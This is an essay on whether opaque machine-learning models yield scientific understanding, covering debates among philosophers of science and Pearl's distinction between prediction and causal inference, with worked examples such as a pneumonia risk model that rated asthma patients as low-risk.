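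Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that they themselves find intelligible. One test of intelligibility is whether they can recognise in outline what the theory implies without doing the full calculation. A physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. A student who can only put numbers into the equation will get a more precise answer but, by this test, understands less. People who rely on a network to do all the calculating would understand even less than the student, because they would not have the equation.

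### Whether understanding must rest on truths

The physicist's picture of the gas is partly false. In its simplest form, the theory treats molecules as points that take up no room and do not attract one another. Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand something through claims they know are false.

Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding why something happens comes close to knowing a correct explanation of it. This view fits the case of an astrologer who can answer endless new questions about people's characters but understands only astrology. Catherine Elgin replies that useful falsehoods are common throughout science and are part of what scientists understand. If any falsehood ruled out understanding, Newton would have understood nothing about the tides, because he explained them by a gravitational force and general relativity does not treat gravity as a force.

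A middle position is that a theory's central claims must be roughly true, and that falsehoods do no harm where they make little difference. This seems right for the gas, because at ordinary pressures molecules are so far apart that their size hardly matters. At very high pressures their size does matter, and the simple theory predicts and explains badly. But applying this standard requires knowing what a theory's claims are and which of them are central. A physicist can list the gas theory's assumptions about molecules on half a page, but nobody has such a list for the lung classifier.

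### Schelling's coins

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan accepts that people understand large networks poorly, but denies that this is the main obstacle to understanding the world through them. The argument starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could racially segregate cities, without discrimination by institutions. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. With eight neighbours, it stays if three match it and moves if only two do. The process repeats until no coin has to move. By then the coins have separated into blocks of each kind, even though the rule allows a coin to stay where it is outnumbered.

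Sullivan first separates understanding the model from understanding the phenomenon. A child could learn everything about the coins without having heard of segregation.

People also don't need to know how a model is implemented to learn from it. Schelling's model works the same way with coins, on a Go board or in any programming language. Sullivan also gives the example of factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One program keeps a running product, while another reduces the problem to 4 times the factorial of 3, then 3 times the factorial of 2, and so on. Both produce 24, and a scientist whose climate model needs factorials can ignore the difference. Sullivan calls such hidden details implementation black boxes. They can include large parts of a process. In Schelling's model, nobody can say in advance which coin will move when, particularly if the program picks coins at random, but the coins still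 separate, and the explanation doesn't depend on any one coin's route.

What Schelling's model explains depends on evidence from outside the model. At first it offered only a how-possibly explanation, which describes a way segregation *could* arise. A how-actually explanation describes why real cities are segregated, and requires evidence that residents have the preferences the model assumes and move because of them. W. A. V. Clark supplied some limited evidence of this in the early 1990s, long after Schelling had published the model. If Clark had found that discrimination was the entire cause, the model would not have explained segregation in any real city, even though its coins would have moved the same way. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Scientists learned more about real segregation by reducing this uncertainty, and would have learned nothing more about it by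 tracking every coin.

To apply this to networks, Sullivan also needs the premise that they are not completely opaque. She concedes that understanding would be "quite limited" if people knew only a model's inputs and outputs. Schelling's model could hardly help to explain segregation if people knew only that mixed boards go in and separated boards come out. But engineers know how they trained and tested a network, and they can use coloured maps to see roughly which parts of an image affect its output. Sullivan considers this enough. If she is right, networks are like the coins, and people mainly lack evidence that connects the model to the world.

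### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan supports the argument with three networks that are about equally hard to understand but, she argues, give very different amounts of understanding.

Andre Esteva and colleagues trained a neural network to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles, and reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, so the link uncertainty is low. Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors understand why they should remove and test certain moles, and may also lead them to new visual signs. The researchers trained it mainly on images of white skin, so any such understanding is limited to patients with white skin.

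Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York built Deep Patient from the medical records of about 700,000 people and tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 conditions. It raised accuracy by 15%. It was good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to foresee, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that it struggled with diabetes because doctors screen for the disease at routine check-ups, so having had the test is little evidence of illness. Deep Patient may therefore rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests instead of on the course of a disease. Sullivan treats its patterns as hypotheses that clinical trials and long-term studies could confirm.

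The link is weakest in a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained on photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it could tell which man was gay 91% of the time. For women, the figure was 83%. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that sexual orientation depends on exposure to hormones in the womb, which would also affect the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which those hormones do not explain. Sullivan adds that other research is evidence against the theory. The network predicts well but does not help us understand why people differ in sexual orientation.

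The comparison is good evidence that links matter. But as the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart point out, it isn't evidence that opacity is unimportant, because the three networks are equally opaque. Similarly, a gardener who gives three plants equal water and different amounts of light may discover that light matters, but can't conclude that water is unimportant.

The faces example even suggests that opacity does matter. Sullivan reports in a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, that Wang and Kosinski used coloured maps to find that their network relied heavily on features such as make-up and hairstyle. By investigating the model, they found that the link was weak.

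Sullivan describes the melanoma network as capturing a dependency of the form "if these visual patterns had not been present, the mole would not have been a melanoma". As a causal claim, this is like explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow. Covering the mole with make-up would remove the pattern but leave the cancer. The pattern does explain why a dermatologist decides to test the mole, and most of what Sullivan says about the case concerns such decisions. But it doesn't explain why the cells became malignant, which a patient who asks about the cancer may well want to know.

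### Whether the network can stay closed

Räz and Beisbart agree that link uncertainty limits understanding but argue that opacity limits it too. They begin with the factorials. A scientist can ignore how a program computes a factorial because everyone knows what a factorial is, and a single line defines it for every whole number. No such definition exists for recognising a handwritten 7. Even if each picture is only 28 by 28 dots, all black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible pictures, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. Nobody has a short description of what a trained network does with the rest. Schelling chose the rule for the coins and could reason about it, but nobody can state the rule that training produces in a network.

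They also doubt that coloured maps provide the missing explanation. Each map covers only one image, and the network may respond differently to the next. To test the maps, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed scrambling a network's parameters and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, as happened with some widely used methods, it can't be describing anything the network has learned.

Räz and Beisbart then ask what kind of understanding Sullivan has in mind. Her examples include accurate prediction, how-possibly explanations and suggestions for further research. These all help, but they fall well short of explaining anything. The how-possibly explanation that Sullivan finds in Deep Patient is particularly weak, because it shows how one model can predict many diseases, not how a person does or could develop schizophrenia. Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can give people objectual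 understanding, a grasp of how the things in a domain are connected, whether or not the connections explain anything. A biologist who learns to sort beetles into species gains some understanding of this kind without learning why the species differ.

Räz and Beisbart's final argument is that researchers do not know why networks succeed. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, and the networks still learned those labels. Such networks can evidently memorise, yet when trained on correct labels they find patterns that hold for new pictures. Researchers could not explain why with existing theories of learning. Räz and Beisbart conclude that a network may be right for the wrong reasons, in which case it can't explain what it predicts. They suggest that a mathematical guarantee of good performance would make this less likely.

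Such a guarantee would help less than they hope, because these theorems usually assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. A lung classifier that relied on the scanner's name would do well on every scan from the same hospital, so it could have an excellent guarantee.

It is more useful to ask which features a particular network relies on. Suppose dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them, and a melanoma network responds to the ruler. Research on the appearance of melanoma would then not link this network to the disease, because that research is about moles. Outside evidence supports a model only if the model uses the features the evidence is about. Räz and Beisbart are therefore right that link uncertainty and opacity are not independent, but this doesn't mean that anyone has to understand the whole network. Cropping out the rulers and testing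 the network again might be enough to show whether it relies on them.

Both sides cite a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals treated them so intensively that few died. Räz and Beisbart think the model succeeded for the wrong reasons. Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, says that it found a real connection but represented the wrong target, since doctors wanted to know who needed treatment. To spot the problem, someone had to notice that the model lowered the predicted risk for asthma and also know, from outside the model, how hospitals treat asthma.

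### How much Sullivan concedes

Sullivan wrote that paper in reply to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. They had distinguished details that never matter, such as the colour of the ink on a map, from details that do, such as which stations a subway line connects. Sullivan answers that people must know a program's goal but don't always need to know its means. A program for drawing a subway map has to get the connections right, but the user doesn't need to know how it computed them. For a trained network, the classification is the goal and the parameters are the means.

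Tamir and Shech also proposed that machine-learning models can teach people only about relationships among features in the data, and that people are wrong to expect the models to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan replies that scientists use those relationships as a means to something else. She and Insa Lawler had argued that a model can induce an explanation without being one. If Deep Patient prompted a study that found why certain patients develop diabetes, the study would contain the explanation, and Deep Patient would have led researchers to it. This is a sensible description of how such models help, but it is close to the modest role that Räz and Beisbart already grant them.

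In the reply to Tamir and Shech, Sullivan also concedes that knowing which features a model uses matters more when people are trying to reduce link uncertainty. How much they need to know depends on the case. In the paper on inductive risk (the risk of harm from accepting a mistaken claim), Sullivan goes further and says that higher stakes call for more transparency as well as more outside evidence. A network that reads handwritten digits needs little of either, while the network trained on faces needs a great deal of both because people have used claims about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics.

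The outside evidence has to cover the data as well as the model. Sullivan discusses a study of racial bias in American police stops that used records of each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers thought asking someone else to judge race from the driving-licence photograph might reduce errors. A model trained on the officers' records could describe them perfectly and still be wrong about bias.

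People can reasonably demand more evidence for an explanation when a mistake would do more harm, but the potential harm doesn't affect whether the explanation is correct. After Sullivan's concessions, the remaining disagreement with Räz and Beisbart is mostly about how often people can establish the link without learning much about the network. They often can when the inputs are few and familiar. It is much harder with lung scans, where the classifier could be using almost anything in the picture.

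### Instruments and formulas

Boge regards networks as mere instruments for prediction, because their parameters represent nothing in the phenomenon. This objection would apply even if people could read every parameter. A network that computes "exclusive or" could describe light switches, the truth of two statements or two events that never happen together. The inputs and output mean something different in each case, but the parameters stay the same and represent nothing. Scientists therefore have to interpret the data beforehand, work out what the trained network represents, and use other knowledge to connect this with a mechanism. Particle physicists can do this when a network sorts collisions into "signal" and "background", because they have already defined the quantities in the data and have a theory of which particles might produce the signal.

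Sullivan has replied that a model can represent something without resembling it. If the colours in a photograph of Barack Obama are inverted, a viewer who knows how to convert them back can still draw the same conclusions about him as from the original. Similarly, a network could represent moles if people knew how to translate facts about the network into claims about moles.

The reply shows that odd-looking parameters don't rule out representation. But nobody has a complete translation for a large network comparable to the familiar method of inverting a photograph. Sullivan allows that opacity may start to matter here. Boge's claim is also less damaging than it first appears, because even a network whose parameters mean nothing can lead scientists to a dependency in the world that they then explain in other ways.

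In 1888 Johannes Rydberg published a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, 1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²). Here λ is the wavelength, R is a constant that physicists measured, and n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ the larger. Setting n₁ to 2 and n₂ to 3 gives about 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The formula predicted the lines very accurately, but nobody knew why it worked until Niels Bohr proposed an explanation in 1913. He suggested that an electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, and that when it drops from one to a lower one, it gives off the difference as light.

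Anyone can understand Rydberg's formula completely, and measurements had established its link to hydrogen as securely as they could. But for 25 years, no one knew the process behind it. Philosophers often call such a model phenomenological, meaning that it describes how observable quantities are related but not what causes the relationship.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that machine-learning models are phenomenological and that Sullivan was wrong to compare them to Schelling's. Schelling had a mechanism but lacked evidence that it operated in any city, while the builders of a neural network have plenty of data but lack a mechanism. Jensen thinks Sullivan therefore expects such models to explain more than they can, and that the real obstacle is mechanism uncertainty, or not knowing what causal process produces the dependency a model has found. *Machine Learning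 and Theory-Ladenness* (2026) also compares machine-learning models with phenomenological ones, because people can build them mostly without relying on the theory of the science in question.

Jensen's term suits the scanner's name well. The hospital's data fully support the connection between the name and cancer, but the doctors don't know how it comes about. Once they find out that the cancer ward has a separate scanner, they can tell that the connection will not hold at a hospital with one scanner for everybody.

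Sullivan could answer that her definition already covers this, since she asks for evidence connecting the causes or dependencies that a model uncovers with those in the target phenomenon. The disagreement is then partly about words, but Jensen's distinction is still useful because the two gaps require different research. Researchers could test whether Deep Patient's pattern for schizophrenia holds elsewhere by trying it on records from 50 other hospitals. If it held in all of them, testing it on more records would not explain why, and researchers would have to study the patients to find out.

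People can understand something about a phenomenon before they know its mechanism. *The Compulsion for Pseudo Mechanisms*, a forum post, gives the example of Gregor Mendel, who captured the most basic properties of inheritance without describing the mechanism by which parents pass on traits. When Mendel let hybrid pea plants fertilise themselves, they produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to three to one. He supposed that each plant carries two factors for the trait and passes on one of them at random. He did not know what the factors were made of, but his account correctly implied that crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled-seeded plant would give round and wrinkled seeds in equal numbers.

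Mendel's account is already an explanation by Woodward's standard, because we can use it to work out correctly what would happen under a different cross. It also passes de Regt's test, since anyone can do this in their head. It explained the ratios in the peas but not what makes a seed wrinkle, which nobody explained until the late twentieth century. A network that had learned only to predict seed shape from a plant's ancestry might have matched Mendel's predictions, but someone would still have had to think of the hereditary factors.

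### Understanding as a skill

All these writers assume that understanding depends mainly on explanations. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* describes a kind that consists of practical skill. A person understands a system in this sense if they have the skills to manipulate it reliably for their purposes and deserve credit for acquiring those skills.

Stuart distinguishes skills from mere abilities. Someone with excellent eyesight sees more of an X-ray than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but doesn't understand more about it. A skilled radiologist has learned through practice to find tumours in X-rays, can control how they search, and could teach someone else. People can acquire such skills before they can describe them. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists, who often developed skills before anyone had spelled out the corresponding methods.

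By this standard the chick sorter understands something about chicks, even if they can't say how they tell females from males. Explanation also requires skill. A student who has memorised Bohr's account of hydrogen but can't use it to answer a new question has not understood it. Stuart concludes that at least some pragmatic understanding is necessary for the other kinds, particularly in science.

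Stuart thinks that current AI systems have abilities but no skills, because they do not act intentionally and aren't responsible for what they can do. Whether responsibility should matter this much is debatable. If a surgeon woke up after a blow to the head with complete mastery of a new operation, patients would hardly care that she deserved no credit for it. Stuart allows for cases of understanding without much effort, such as learning a new road sign, but regards them as deviant. The claim about people doesn't depend on how much responsibility matters. A scientist can still acquire skills by practising with an opaque model.

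It is less clear whether these skills are with the tool or with what it is applied to. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that AlphaFold's database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, but that a predictive model does not necessarily propose explanatory hypotheses. Stuart nevertheless says that any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, because the program's abilities combine with people's skills. Elsewhere Stuart says, more cautiously, that people who learn to use such a tool primarily understand the tool, and only indirectly understand what they apply it to.

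Opaque models may or may not increase people's pragmatic understanding of the world. Suppose two biologists have used AlphaFold for five years. One can tell which predictions look doubtful, has learned what sort of change to a protein tends to spoil its shape, and uses this to design experiments. The other enters a sequence and copies out the result. If the program became unavailable, the first biologist would still know a good deal about proteins, while the second would have learned little beyond how to operate the program. To find out whether a model has increased people's understanding, someone would have to test them on the phenomenon without the model, because how well they work with it is a poor guide.

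### A sealed box that is never wrong

Suppose a hospital acquires a sealed box. A doctor enters a patient's medical record, and the box displays whether that patient will develop lung cancer within five years. Its predictions are always correct. Nobody knows who made it or how it works.

Nobody would say that the patient will develop cancer *because* the box displays that prediction. Yet Hempel's account seems to count the box's output as an explanation, since the display and the reliable generalisation "Whatever the box displays comes true" together imply that the patient will develop cancer. The flagpole example raised the same problem for Hempel. A follower of Kitcher would find nothing unified in a list of results, and de Regt would note that the doctor can't anticipate any of them.

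Sullivan concedes that people gain little understanding from a model when they know only its inputs and outputs, so she would expect little from the box by itself. People who already know the subject well are an exception. A mathematician understands factorials no less for using a sealed box to compute them, and doctors who already knew how lung cancer arises would lose no understanding by using a box to predict it. Räz and Beisbart would agree that the box explains nothing, and would add that real networks are more like it than Sullivan thinks. Boge would call it a perfect instrument. For Jensen, the flawless record would show that the dependency between records and cancer is real, but would not reduce uncertainty about the mechanism. Stuart could credit doctors with understanding if they learned to use the box to decide whom to examine early, though their understanding would mostly be of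 the box.

Räz and Beisbart would advise the hospital to examine how the model works internally. Sullivan would look for outside evidence that connects the model's results to what is already known about cancer, and Jensen would look for the process in the lungs, which is what the patient is asking about. Examining the model could save years of work by showing which entries in the record matter, but someone would still have to find out how the things they record affect the lungs.

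Woodward would want to know what happens when a doctor changes an entry. Suppose the box displays "cancer" for a patient whose record lists 20 cigarettes a day, and "no cancer" when the doctor changes that entry to zero. If the box is also right about what would happen to this patient after giving up smoking, the doctor has learned something about why the patient is at risk, and could learn more by changing other entries one at a time. But the box could predict perfectly from records as they actually occur and still be wrong about the effect of giving up smoking, because people who don't smoke also differ from smokers in their jobs, diets and incomes.

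## Why prediction does not settle what causes what

An existing difference between patients, such as whether they smoke, is distinct from a change that someone makes to a patient. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this distinction and sorted questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing covers what one observation indicates about another. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability that Y is 1 among the cases where X happens to be 1. If X = 1 means that a person smokes and Y = 1 means that they develop lung cancer, this is the rate of lung cancer among smokers. Doing covers interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that Y would be 1 if someone made X equal to 1 in every case, whatever it would otherwise have been. Imagining covers what would have happened if something had been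 different, given what did happen. For example, a widow might ask whether her husband would be alive if he had never smoked.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between seeing and doing with two dice. Someone rolls them out of sight and reports only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is 0. But if the person decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is still 0 in one roll out of six.

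The lung classifier's training was of a kind called supervised learning, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places at the level of seeing.

### Two lights on a panel

Suppose a panel in the hospital basement has two lights, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they agree 80% of the time. An engineer who has watched them for a year has this record:

| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
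| X on | 40% | 10% |
| X off | 10% | 40% |

When X is on, the engineer can predict that Y is on and be right 80% of the time. But the record fits two opposite wirings. X may come on at random and Y copy it, with a fault that makes Y do the opposite one time in five. Or Y may come on at random and X may be the faulty copy.

Now the engineer disconnects X from whatever normally controls it and switches it on by hand. If X controls Y, Y will be on with probability 0.8. If Y controls X, switching X on doesn't affect Y, which will be on with probability 0.5. So P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.8 under both wirings, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8 under one and 0.5 under the other. Watching the system for longer would make the table more precise but wouldn't help the engineer choose between the two wirings.

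A third possibility is a hidden timer that X follows exactly and Y follows 80% of the time. This would produce the same table, and switching X on by hand would again leave Y at 0.5. If the engineer noticed that X always changes a second before Y, she could rule out Y as the cause, but not the timer.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the lights example generalizes. Their theorem is about structural causal models, in which a rule sets each variable's value from other variables and from chance. An intervention replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Scientists with a complete model could answer every question at all three levels, but they rarely have one. They usually have only data that such a model might have produced.

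According to the theorem, data from one level almost never determine the answers at the next. For almost any model, there is another that matches it on everything at the lower level but differs on something at the higher one. "Almost" here means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

Observations alone never fully determine the effects of interventions, and the proof is fairly simple in outline. If the variables are correlated, a rival causal model can fit the same observations by having a single hidden cause produce all the correlations, with no observed variable affecting any other, as with the timer. If they are uncorrelated, a rival model can include an effect that doesn't show up in the observations. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may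 be useless, or giving it to everyone might raise recovery to 75%, if it would cure a quarter of all patients and those patients never take it.

The step from doing to imagining fails for a different reason. Suppose that in a large trial, half the patients given a drug survive, as do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. If a patient took the drug and died, the drug did not cause the death on the first account but did on the second. A bigger trial would not help, because nobody can run it again on the same people without the drug, as Pearl points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). One exception is when Y always equals X. An experiment that establishes this also establishes what Y would have been if X had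 been different.

Causal knowledge is still possible under the theorem, but it requires a causal premise or an experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues use the slogan "no causes-in, no causes-out", from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, to sum up this requirement.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model that Sullivan, Räz and Beisbart disagree about comes from a large project in the mid-1990s, which was meant to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, a network tested on one set of records would have rated the patient who died as riskier 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight.

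Another team had trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules from the same records. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia patients, but the rule matched a true pattern in the records, because patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care.

Some invented numbers show how a hospital could do harm by acting on this pattern.

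| Patients (invented numbers) | Usual treatment | Deaths per 1,000 with it | Deaths per 1,000 if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care | 50 | 300 |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 110 | 150 |

A model trained on the hospital's records learns from the third column and rates patients with asthma as safer. If the hospital needs to send 1,000 patients home and follows the model, it will choose patients with asthma, and 250 more of them will die. Sending home 1,000 patients without asthma instead would cause 40 extra deaths. In Pearl's notation, P(death | asthma) is 0.05, while P(death | asthma, do(sent home)) is 0.30.

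The model correctly predicts what it was trained to predict. A test on withheld patients would confirm the 5%, because those patients had intensive care too. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that a later model with the same pattern is good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

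The explanation was not in the records either. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the doctors considered the rule and said such patients had *probably* been admitted at once, a very plausible judgement based on how hospitals work.

The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them change the weight by hand. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a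 history of chest pain. They suspected that patients with these conditions had received earlier or more aggressive care.

Reading the model helped the researchers a great deal because they could see what to question, but they couldn't learn the right weight from it. A weight of zero would imply that asthma is harmless, which no doctor believes, and choosing a positive weight requires an estimate of what happens to people with asthma who don't get intensive care. Records of the few patients with asthma whom doctors had sent home would be a poor guide if those patients had the mildest cases.

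### How to get from seeing to doing

The most direct way to find out what causes what is to experiment. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a treatment, so the severity of the illness doesn't affect who is treated, and any difference in outcomes beyond chance comes from the treatment. But Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. A hospital could not, for example, choose at random which pneumonia patients with asthma to send home.

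A trial can also mislead someone who looks only at its average. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug for a deadly disease. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, against 32% of those who don't. Yet a trial would show that only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. The drug saves the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. An official who relied on the first comparison would give the drug to everybody, and only 25% would survive. Relying on the trial alone would lead the official to ban the drug, and some patients whom the doctors had been saving would die.

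Where no one can experiment, people have to add assumptions about what affects what. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, imagines a population in which smoking causes heart disease but smokers also exercise more. These invented figures fit the description:

| Share with heart disease | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% of 80 | 5% of 20 |
| People who don't | 40% of 20 | 30% of 80 |
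| Everyone | 16% of 100 | 25% of 100 |

Smokers do worse in each of the first two rows but better overall, because most of them exercise. To estimate the effect of smoking, one can work out the rate for each level of exercise and then weight it by how common that level is in the whole population:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Z is exercise, and the sum is over its possible values. Half of these people exercise, so the rate would be 25% if everyone smoked and 17.5% if nobody did.

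That calculation assumes that nothing else relevant differs between smokers and non-smokers, and that smoking doesn't change how much people exercise. If smoking made people take up exercise, the bottom row would be the correct comparison, and making everyone smoke would reduce heart disease. The table is consistent with both readings, and people reject the second because of what they already know about smoking and exercise.

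It is also unsafe to hold every factor fixed just in case. Cartwright discusses a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which had rejected a larger share of women than of men. Within most of the 85 departments the difference disappeared or was reversed, because women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. This was a reasonable defence against discrimination charges, since applying to a popular department does cause rejections. But nobody would have accepted the defence if the difference had disappeared only when applicants were grouped by roller-skating ability, because that ability does not cause rejections.

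People know the causal structure of some systems because they built them, which is not true of pneumonia. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) finds that, because of how language models are built, the same probabilities can answer questions at all three levels, as long as one changes only the starting variable, which nothing else in the model affects.

### Relations that stay the same

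Comparing different settings can also help show whether X controls Y or Y controls X. Suppose a second hospital has the same panel, but X is on 90% of the time there. If X controls Y, Y is still on in 80% of the cases where X is on, because the wire between them hasn't changed. But among the cases where Y is on, the share with X on rises from 80% in the first hospital to about 97% in the second. If Y controlled X, that share would stay the same instead. Two sets of observations can therefore show the direction of control when neither set could alone, without anyone touching a switch.

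Jonas Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). The method looks for a set of variables whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting, because the true causes should form such a set. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) gives a small example with two possible predictors. Of all the ways to combine them, only predicting from the cause alone gives the same average error in every setting.

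Such a comparison could have helped people notice the problem in the pneumonia case. People with asthma would presumably have died at a much higher rate in a hospital that kept them on an ordinary ward, and a rule that changed so much between hospitals would have looked suspicious.

A relation that is stable across settings may still not be causal. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (2018) states one condition for the method, that nothing that differs between the settings acts directly on the outcome, and adds that hidden causes can defeat it. For example, low air pressure brings storms, and an accurate barometer's reading may relate to the weather in much the same way in every town, however often the pressure falls there. But pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. Someone relying on observation alone would need a town where people had tampered with the barometers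 to discover this. The settings have to differ in the right way, and it usually takes some causal knowledge to tell whether they do.

### Whether science needs causes at all

Bertrand Russell thought that the search for causes was a mistake, at least in an advanced science. In *On the Notion of Cause* (1912), he called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" that had survived, like the monarchy, because people wrongly thought it harmless.

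One of his arguments concerns the principle "same cause, same effect". If I put a penny in a ticket machine, a ticket comes out, unless an earthquake happens first. To guarantee the ticket, the cause would have to include the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere. A cause that included the machine's whole environment would be so detailed that it would probably never happen again, and a law about it would be useless.

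Russell also pointed out that astronomers don't work with such laws. They use equations that give the planets' positions at any moment, earlier or later, from their positions at any two moments, so the future determines the past as much as the reverse. In such a system, he wrote, "there is merely a formula". He allowed that rules such as "stones break windows" are useful in daily life and in the infancy of a science. If he was right, a model that predicts well without representing causes may not be missing anything that a mature science would supply.

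Cartwright replied by citing a letter from an insurance company for college teachers. The company said its customers lived longer on average than those of ordinary insurers, but that it would be untrue to tell her she'd live longer if she bought a policy. Buying a policy and stopping smoking are both associated with longer lives, but only stopping smoking lengthens life, so the association can't explain why one strategy works and the other doesn't. Cartwright agreed with Russell that causal laws can't be derived from laws of association. She concluded that the world must contain both kinds of law, because whether a strategy works is a matter of fact.

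Russell thought it was a confusion to say that people can alter the future but not the past. People's wishes about the future often come true, he said, and an effect comes after its cause by definition. This doesn't answer Cartwright. Someone who buys a life insurance policy and someone who stops smoking may both wish for a long life and get one. The question is which of them got it because of what they did.

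Russell's view has lasted better in physics. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Causal Reasoning in Physics*, most philosophers of physics agree that causes play no essential part in its fundamental theories. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* reports Pearl's point that an intervention comes from outside a system, and nothing is outside the universe. A doctor, however, can intervene on a patient's lungs from outside them. This difference helps to explain why both sides can be partly right.

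Even physicists reason about causes when they have limited data. In 2016 they announced that detectors in Washington and Louisiana had picked up matching signals, and inferred that two black holes had collided. To calculate the collision from the equations alone, they would have needed to know the exact state of a region many light-years across. They relied instead on the assumption that such a close match has a common cause in the past. *Notes to Causation in Physics* (Frisch, 2020) points out that Russell himself changed his mind, writing in 1927 that "all science rests upon induction and causality".

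How much people need to know about the causes behind a prediction depends on what they do with it. A family that leaves Destin ahead of a hurricane doesn't change where the storm comes ashore, so they can act on the forecast without knowing what would have changed its path. They do need to know that driving inland will keep them out of the flood, but they didn't learn that from the forecast. In contrast, a hospital that sends patients with asthma home because a model predicts they will do well takes away the treatment that had made the prediction come true.

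## Whether trained systems learn causes

A doctor who knew why pneumonia patients with asthma were surviving could have predicted what would happen to them if the intensive care unit closed, but the models trained on the hospital's records could not, because those records only covered the usual treatment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that in a wide class of cases a system cannot cope with such changes without learning what causes what. They use "agent" to mean any system that chooses between options to get a good result, including a classifier that chooses a label. If an agent keeps choosing well under a large enough range of changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment.

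### Reading the wiring from an agent's bets

The two lights in the hospital basement illustrate the proof. When someone switches X on by hand, Y is on with probability 0.8 if X controls Y, and 0.5 if Y controls X.

Suppose an agent bets on whether Y is on or off. A correct bet earns 4 points if Y is on and 1 point if Y is off, and a wrong bet earns nothing. Before each bet, the engineer announces the probability q that she will switch X on by hand. Otherwise she will switch Y off by hand. If p is the probability that Y is on after she switches X on, the overall probability that Y is on is qp. Betting "on" earns 4qp on average and betting "off" earns 1 − qp, so the best bet changes from "off" to "on" when qp reaches 0.2.

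| Wiring | p | Value of q at which the best bet changes |
|---|---|---|
| X controls Y | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Y controls X | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The engineer can therefore tell whether X controls Y just by watching where a perfect agent switches from one bet to the other. In the general proof, the engineer does the same for every variable that affects the payoff, changing one at a time while holding the others fixed. The engineer can then work out from the switching points which variables directly affect which, and how strongly.

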